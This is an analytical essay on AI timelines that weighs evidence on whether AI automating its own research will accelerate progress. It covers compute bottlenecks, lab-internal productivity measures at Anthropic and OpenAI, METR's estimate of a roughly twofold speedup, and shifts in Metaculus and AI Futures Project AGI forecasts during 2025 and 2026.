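Researchers disagree about which row describes AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They find that software probably improved faster, which puts returns above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which puts returns at exactly 1. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett consider a runaway loop about as likely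 as not if researchers are the only input, but they think that assumption is false. The first model for *AI 2027* left out this growing difficulty. According to Wiblin, including it delayed the forecast's dates by one to two years.

Today AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each better model has to add to research effort for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those seven points would then have to triple research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. They estimate that each point since coding agents arrived has added at most about 9%, so the loop isn't yet sustaining itself, though they think the figure is rising.

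This estimate is sensitive to its assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. If the tenfold estimate were right and nothing else changed, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But the 9% is based on Anthropic staff reporting a fourfold speedup, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A twofold speedup would give only 4%.

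### Do limited chips stop it?

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company replaced its staff with a million AI researchers, they would all have to wait for time on the same chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits what any number of researchers can do. If computing is a share c of research spending and the elasticity is σ, unlimited researchers can multiply the pace of research by at most c^(−σ/(1−σ)). For a company that spends 60% of its research budget on computing and 40% on researchers, the limits are:

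| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (equivalent to Amdahl's law) | 1.67 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | about 100 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett note that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They think a similar value for AI research would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. But they know of no good estimate for AI research, and raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the limit on efficiency gains thirtyfold. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

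On balance, the indirect evidence suggests that chips matter a good deal. Erdil and Barnett note that in AI, software efficiency and the computing power used for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other software fields. Wiblin infers from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic considers computing a much more important input than staff. He also repeats a researcher's remark that some work that took a machine-learning PhD student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, while the field's rate of progress has stayed roughly constant. That anecdote is better evidence that problems get harder than that chips are scarce, because researchers also had far more chips each year.

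A more technical worry is that many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which capability is the size of the training run multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the size of the run. With a run of size 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds a larger data centre. But developers may have found improvements of this kind because they expected to keep building larger data centres, and might find other kinds if they couldn't.

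Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of computing power and training runs that last months would slow the loop, but thinks there are plausible ways around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This works well for small experiments, but less well if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near the size of the newest models.

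In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. Wiblin is less sure, saying that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double the rate of progress, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold.

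AI companies could settle some of this with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling researchers alone would achieve little, that would be strong evidence against the fast version of this route.

### The case for the rest of the economy first

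Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will transform the economy mostly by automating ordinary jobs, which should produce most of the value and growth. They estimate that private and public research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

This argument is strong on where the economic value is but weak on AI timelines. An AI company has reason to automate its own research even if research is a small part of the economy, because it wants a better model than its competitors have.

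Their point about skills matters more for timelines. They judged that, of 14 tasks medical scientists do, a system with only abstract reasoning could do six, including only one of the five most important. Researchers also have to work with colleagues and equipment and keep long projects on track. By the time AI can do all this, it should already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, and the public would have noticed. If that is right, the performance of office agents is an early sign of how close automated research is, and the agents' failure in 2025 does count against short timelines.

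Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who don't handle tissue samples or toxic materials. Most of an AI researcher's work happens on a computer, and much of it leaves a written record. Erdil and Barnett's argument still applies to coordination, long projects and judgment, but these are smaller obstacles to automation than laboratory work. One of the two wrote in the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that he expects AI to match or surpass people in virtually every domain in the long run, so the argument isn't that AI will never get there.

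The loop could also speed up without producing AGI. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that produce economic value, and show that the loop needs only the narrow ones. This supports the claim that a laboratory can speed up its research without customers, but it also means the loop might produce astonishing mathematics and code while progress in messy work stays slow. Even the narrow acceleration may be brief if AI improves only some parts of model training. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

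Patel thinks wide deployment is how AI will keep getting more intelligent. In his December 2025 essay, he expects continual learning to drive most of the improvement after AGI, as many copies of a system do different jobs and a shared model absorbs what they learn. On this view, an AI used only inside a laboratory would miss most of that learning. He also writes, in a line Wiblin quotes, that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

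Patel's mechanism can't have slowed progress much in 2025, because that year's agents couldn't learn on the job, however many people used them. It would start to matter once someone solved continual learning, which automated researchers might do. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system working to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates itself in use. Patel finds this implausible, and so far there is no evidence either way.

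### How adoption still reaches the laboratories

Even if automated research comes first, the companies doing it depend on the outside world for money, data and chips.

Revenue is the most direct link. A better model earns more, which lets the company buy more chips to help train an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can work through one company's sales without any visible effect on national output. It is slower than the research loop because the company has to wait for new data centres. Because adoption in 2026 is uncertain, Amodei has refused to order enough computing for another year of tenfold growth, which limits the chips Anthropic will have in 2027.

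AI labs can spend revenue on chips whether it comes from programmers or travel agencies. OpenAI halved its forecast of agent revenue for 2025, but agents were a small part of its sales, so the failure of general agents barely affected its budget. The labs also still get most of their money from investors, who base their decisions on what they expect to happen.

Use also supplies data, because developers can see where agents fail at real work and build practice tasks from those failures. For automating AI research, the most useful data come from the companies' own researchers, whom they can observe without asking customers. Office use becomes important if AI research needs the same general skills as office work, or if the goal is AGI. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, which would make the link between use and AI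 progress stronger than it looks.

A company that runs short of chips could also use AI to make more of them. Erdil and Barnett say this would require deploying AI throughout the chip industry, and probably among its suppliers too. So if limited computing stops the software loop, the date depends on adoption in factories outside AI laboratories.

### The limit on inputs around 2028 to 2032

AI has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses, and this can't continue for long. The supply of AI computing has kept tripling, but Wiblin says the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI uses a tenth of all advanced chips and needs twice as many each year, while production grows by 20% a year. Its share would be 17% after one year, 28% after two, 46% after three and 77% after four. In the fifth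 year it would need more chips than are made.

Wiblin therefore calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period for AGI or self-improving AI. If present growth continued, AI would take up a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by 2032. After that, progress would depend on building more chip factories and better chips, which is much slower. He still thinks AGI would almost certainly arrive eventually.

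Money may run short at about the same time. The next step up might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors have so far funded AI on the basis of promises, but they are unlikely to spend that much without evidence that AI can replace human labour on a large scale. Large technology companies are already spending about $600 billion on AI in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that the data centres need to earn about that much every year to give a good return. Revenue from coding alone may not be enough, so broad adoption matters much more for the training runs of 2030 than it did for those of 2025.

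Adoption could also slow this route. Erdil and Barnett expect that waves of job losses would change public opinion well before AI transforms science. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Opposition would probably stop more projects if people had lost work to AI.

### Which adoption to watch

| Kind of adoption | Effect on the date of automated AI research |
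|---|---|
| AI companies' use of agents in their own research | Direct, because this is the loop itself |
| Coding agents sold to software firms | Large, because they pay for chips and do work close to AI research |
| Chatbot subscriptions and other sales | Moderate, through revenue alone |
| General agents for office work and errands | Small at first, larger as investors need proof that AI can replace labour |
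| AI in the chip industry | Small unless limited computing stops the software loop |

Most of the disappointment in 2025 was in the fourth row. It weakens the case for automated research by 2028 only to the extent that the agents failed because they lacked skills that AI researchers also need, such as staying on track for weeks and noticing their own mistakes. We can't tell from a low user count whether they lacked those skills, so the failures in tests with the obstacles removed are much better evidence about this route than ChatGPT Agent's lost subscribers.

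If AI hasn't automated its own research by about 2030, the fourth row of the table would rank higher. The companies would then need customers across the whole economy to pay for the next generation of models, so the slow spread of office agents would delay AGI.

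## Is AI speeding up research inside the laboratories?

AI companies face fewer obstacles to deploying agents than their customers do, so low use of agents at an AI company would be much clearer evidence that the agents aren't capable enough than low use at a bank.

Use of AI agents inside the laboratories was also fairly low until early 2026. The median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay. At Anthropic, Claude "led" under 1% of AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Better models are the most likely reason for such a fast change, which suggests that the agents of 2025 weren't good enough for most of this work. It is harder to say whether the research itself is now faster.

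### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives several measures of how much Claude does:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into production code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, against low single digits before February 2025 | A routine line counts as much as a crucial one |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
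| Staff estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | 4 times, the median of 130 research staff in March 2026 | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Success of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 52-fold in April 2026, against 3-fold in May 2025 | Someone else sets the goal, and it is easy to check |

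The last result is the most impressive, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean real training runs got 52 times faster.

The staff estimates are the weakest evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

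### Can Claude choose what to try next?

To test models' research judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed each model only the work before the detour and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

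These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Assuming no ties, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of improvement, but Claude was still a worse guide than the researchers it worked with.

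Agents do much better when people have already chosen the problem and how to score it. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it was less useful than it looked from the score.

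### Who leads the work?

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI does. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, which Claude rates each month using Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large parts of a task under close direction at AL3. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

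According to Globaia, the share of work at AL4 was 1% in March, then 3%, 12%, 14% and 22%, and reached 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Being within one level is a loose test, because a rater who always answered AL3 would pass whenever the staff said AL2, AL3 or AL4. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so staff often disagree about whether AI is leading. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index is probably better evidence that Claude's role is growing quickly than that it has reached a particular level.

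AI's role also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI rated 62 tasks at leading AI companies on the same scale. It judged that AI typically leads in writing code, reviewing code and launching training runs. It rated choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and dividing up computing power at level 1, which means AI helps people think and people decide. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses.

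### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. By October its agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the six months to July, more than half of the successes on tasks of that length had needed a person to intervene at least once. If that was still true in October, agents finished fewer than 18% of these tasks without help.

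OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent running around the clock. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had many more chips to run them on. They now post fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. These changes may be better evidence than the experiment counts, since nobody has much reason to exaggerate them, and they suggest that agents have removed a source of delay.

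Very little of the text OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. This somewhat understates their role in planning, since a decision takes far less text than a program. But OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. Naam's much gloomier reading of OpenAI's data, an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes, concerns what agents do reliably. Agents could still be very useful to someone who checks their work.

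### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before. A comment on Thomas Kwa's post about this figure suggests a way to see where the extra code goes. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and the other work each idea needs stays the same. Even if coding took no time, they could pursue at most twice as many ideas. Eight times as much code would then mean at least four times as much code per idea.

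Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had managed without them, so the errors probably weren't delaying the next model. The extra code also has to be reviewed, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

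A rough calculation shows how the gain shrinks on its way to a better model. The shares are made up, but not unreasonable:

1. Researchers produce 8 times as much code. If 1% more code adds 0.4% to what a researcher gets done, each one gets 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times, as much done.
2. Research also needs chips. If 1% more work by researchers adds 0.4% to research as a whole, research goes 2.3^0.4, or about 1.4 times, as fast.
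3. Models also improve because companies train bigger ones. If better algorithms account for half of the improvement, progress as a whole is about 1.2 times as fast.

A company could therefore truthfully report that it produces eight times as much code while its models improve only 20% faster, a speedup that would be hard to see in benchmark scores.

### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

The benchmark scores suggest a larger change than that. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic from the inside with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

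METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which is more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up, as Naam believes. But 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own doubts: the index covers work that is easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been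 unusually slow.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards the same figure. In August it published a report describing a large but less than twofold speedup from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. According to Zvi, the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

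METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, converts into a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If METR is right, a larger model can't fully explain the jump that Wiblin noticed with Mythos Preview. The gains came mostly from AI assisting researchers, since it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

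The productivity figures don't easily account for a speedup this large. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Under the second and third steps above, a 12-fold productivity gain would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, almost exactly the rate in the index. But the 12-fold figure covers only the latest model, at the end of the period. The fourfold estimate from March would give only about 1.4 times. Either chips limit research less than the calculation assumes, or something besides staff productivity raised the scores.

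Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic would probably withhold the evidence whether it was strong or weak, since publishing it would also help competitors.

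### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

METR's finding is more compatible than it appears with the September estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on both. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding staff and chips, and Anthropic is still adding them.

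A loop below that threshold still speeds up research, but only up to a limit. If L is the loop's strength as a fraction of the threshold, and a company keeps adding staff and chips at its old rate, algorithmic progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − L) times its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% more research effort per index point, against the 15% needed, which would make L 0.6 and the limit 2.5 times the old pace. If staff productivity only doubles, the estimate falls to 4% and the limit to about 1.4 times. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is between the two, about what a loop below the threshold would produce, although the comparison is loose because the figure covers overall progress, not only algorithms.

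The loop is also below the threshold according to the newer polls. Staff estimates of their productivity tripled between March and October, while the index rose about 17 points at METR's rate. Even if we take the polls at face value, that is a compounded increase of less than 7% per point. This is only a rough check, because the March and October polls asked different people in different ways.

METR is more worried about what comes next. It saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. According to Globaia, a one-time jump fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If it was a one-time jump, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old rate, while a strengthening loop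 should push it well past that during 2027.

Better data could settle the question sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of to people. That share should rise if agents are replacing researchers, though it would also rise if companies simply ran bigger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for how much any laboratory spends on running AI for its own research. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for the median researcher provides some of this data, and McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

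## How did AGI forecasts move during 2025 and after?

One widely quoted public forecast of AGI moved more than two years later during 2025, then three years earlier by late October 2026. It comes from Metaculus, a website that combines probability distributions, which anyone can submit, into one community forecast per question. Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and both define AGI by a list of tests that have little to do with agents working in offices.

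### What the Metaculus questions ask

A user called Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Its early wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things a typical college-educated person would find easy:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of an old competition called the Loebner Silver Prize.
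- Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

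The system must also be able to explain its answers, so a developer couldn't pass by bundling four specialised programs together.

The harder question is when the first "general AI system" will be devised. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a copy of it titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware, average 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

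An agent could do most of an accountant's job and fail both questions. The dates can therefore move for reasons unrelated to agents:

- The harder question depends on robotics, which advances separately from office software.
- A model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject a system that does the maths easily.
- Somebody has to run the tests, and an AI company gains little by trying its newest model on Montezuma's Revenge.
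- The crowd changes. About 1,440 people had answered the harder question in a copy from December 2024, and about 1,900 had by October 2026.

### The dates

The past values below come mostly from stored copies of Metaculus's pages, which may show a forecast somewhat older than the copy. The figures for the start of 2025 and for January 2026 come from Wiblin, and the first of two copies from early 2026 is from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The last column shows the range containing the middle half of the community's probability.

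| Date | Weakly general AI, median | First general AI system, median | First general AI system, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 | – | – |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | – | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
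| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | – |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | – |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

How far AGI forecasts moved back in 2025 depends on the starting point. Wiblin's two dates are 28 months apart. The delay is 22 months if measured from the December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and 43 months if measured from the February 2025 copy. The first reasoning models had excited forecasters that winter, so part of the later delay reversed a recent shortening of timelines. In 2023 the median was October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, very close to the median at the end of 2024.

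The 2026 shortening came mostly from people abandoning very late dates. Between the two Octobers, the early end of the middle half moved by seven months, while the late end moved by nearly nine years, from June 2045 to October 2036.

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the weaker question moved ten months later, while the median for the harder question moved eight months earlier. Better AI should make both dates earlier, so the weaker question's date probably reflected doubts about whether anyone would run the tests or accept the result. In a copy of the Metaculus page archived in October 2026, the weaker question's 25th percentile was September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Forecasters therefore gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. This makes sense because the question's early wording dates the answer from a system's public description, even if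 judges accept it later.

### Other platforms and panels

Bettors on Manifold were never very confident that AGI was close. In April 2025, bettors in the market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* put the chance of AGI at 5% by the end of that year, 19% by the end of 2026 and 34% by the end of 2027. The market loosely defined AGI as AI that can understand and learn much as a human does.

A year later, Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question showed an expected date in 2036, nearly four years after the previous month's Metaculus median. The gap is weak evidence that the two sites disagree, because only 23 people seem to have traded on Manifold's copy and an expected date is a mean, not a median. Moving 5% of the probability from 2035 to 2095 would add three years to the mean without changing a median of 2032.

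The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and its median forecast for AGI was 2050.

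The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The typical panelist put the chance of that at 80%, so the panel gave AGI only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050.

In July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus's harder question was 2032. The panel's definition is demanding, but it doesn't require a robot that can build a model car, so definitions probably don't explain the whole 18-year gap. The two groups also differ in membership, since Metaculus attracts people who already follow AI closely and the institute recruits its panel.

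The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. Lee points out that nobody will be able to score this prediction. The report had graded its own ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

### What the AI Futures Project changed in 2025

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed short-timeline forecasts, and newspapers misreported them more than most. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50%.

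Daniel Kokotajlo, the director of the AI 2027 project, had begun pushing his forecast later before the scenario was published. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, recounts that his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. By August 2025, his median for AGI was the end of 2029.

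In December the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant part of the shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated.

The Irish Examiner then reported that autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s and that 2034 was "the new horizon" for superintelligence. The project published a correction in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, several major newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one, which made the shift look larger than it was.

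The 2034 date also wasn't Kokotajlo's. It probably came from the default settings on the project's website, which were those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation at the time was late 2029. The project later switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce confusion.

### How much of the lengthening came from agents?

Part of the shift came from time passing without AGI arriving. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 and it doesn't, the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%, so the new median is the date by which the forecaster had previously given AGI a 55% chance. On the distribution Metaculus showed in February 2025, that is a year or so after the old median, even if the forecaster learned nothing else all year. By Wiblin's dates, AGI was six and a half years away at the start of 2025 and nearly eight years away in January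 2026, so only about 15 months of the 28-month shift reflect people thinking that AGI was further off than before.

The timing makes GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025 a weak explanation for those 15 months. On July 18, the median for weakly general AI was May 2, 2027, according to that day's copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). By August 31, after the launches of both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the median was April 19, slightly earlier. The six-month delay came in September and October. The question is a poor measure, as its behaviour in 2026 showed, but a shock should still have moved it somewhat. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was "bang on" the existing trend in capabilities and a flop only in the public imagination. Kokotajlo did lengthen his timeline that August, so GPT-5 may have mattered more to people who studied it closely.

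Doubts about scaling probably mattered more than slow adoption of agents. Wiblin gives them the most space in his January account, including Ord's argument that companies couldn't repeat the gains from longer thinking and reinforcement learning. These doubts would have pushed forecasts later even if offices had widely adopted agents.

Two of Wiblin's other reasons do involve agents. One is that reasoning didn't carry over from maths and code to errands such as booking a flight. The other, which is about adoption, is the growing gap between what models could do in demonstrations and how little they changed most workplaces. That gap led people to distrust impressive demonstrations.

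One to two years of the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast came from adding the growing difficulty of research to its model, not from how agents performed in 2025. The three-to-five-year figure is larger because it compares the outputs of two whole models, which also differ in other ways.

Nobody surveyed Metaculus users about their reasons, so any division of the 15 months is a guess. Attributing a few months to the low use of agents seems reasonable, while attributing a full year would leave only three months for the technical doubts that people in the industry were discussing. Agents can move the forecast, though. The median came forward by 14 months between late January and mid-March 2026, according to a later copy on Longterm Wiki, just after many programmers had adopted coding agents. New METR results and fast-growing revenue arrived in the same weeks, so the whole change can't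 be credited to agents.

### The turn in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

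They gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks, added newly tested models, and cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he now thought an Automated Coder needed an 80% time horizon of one year of work instead of three.

A rough calculation shows how much the last two changes matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and a work year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon is about 11 doublings away and a three-year horizon about 12.5.

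- At 5.5 months per doubling, the three-year horizon takes 69 months.
- At 4 months per doubling, it takes 50 months.
- At 4 months per doubling, the one-year horizon takes 44 months.

The faster doubling therefore saves about 19 months and the lower requirement another 6. But 44 months after February 2026 is October 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's new median, so his date requires the doubling time to get shorter.

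In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this and that the choice can change predictions vastly. It also isn't clear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they added a method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. The method estimates how long the uplift minus one takes to double, then extends that trend to the level an Automated Coder would provide. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast now and the uplift minus one doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months. This method and another based on revenue made their dates only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident.

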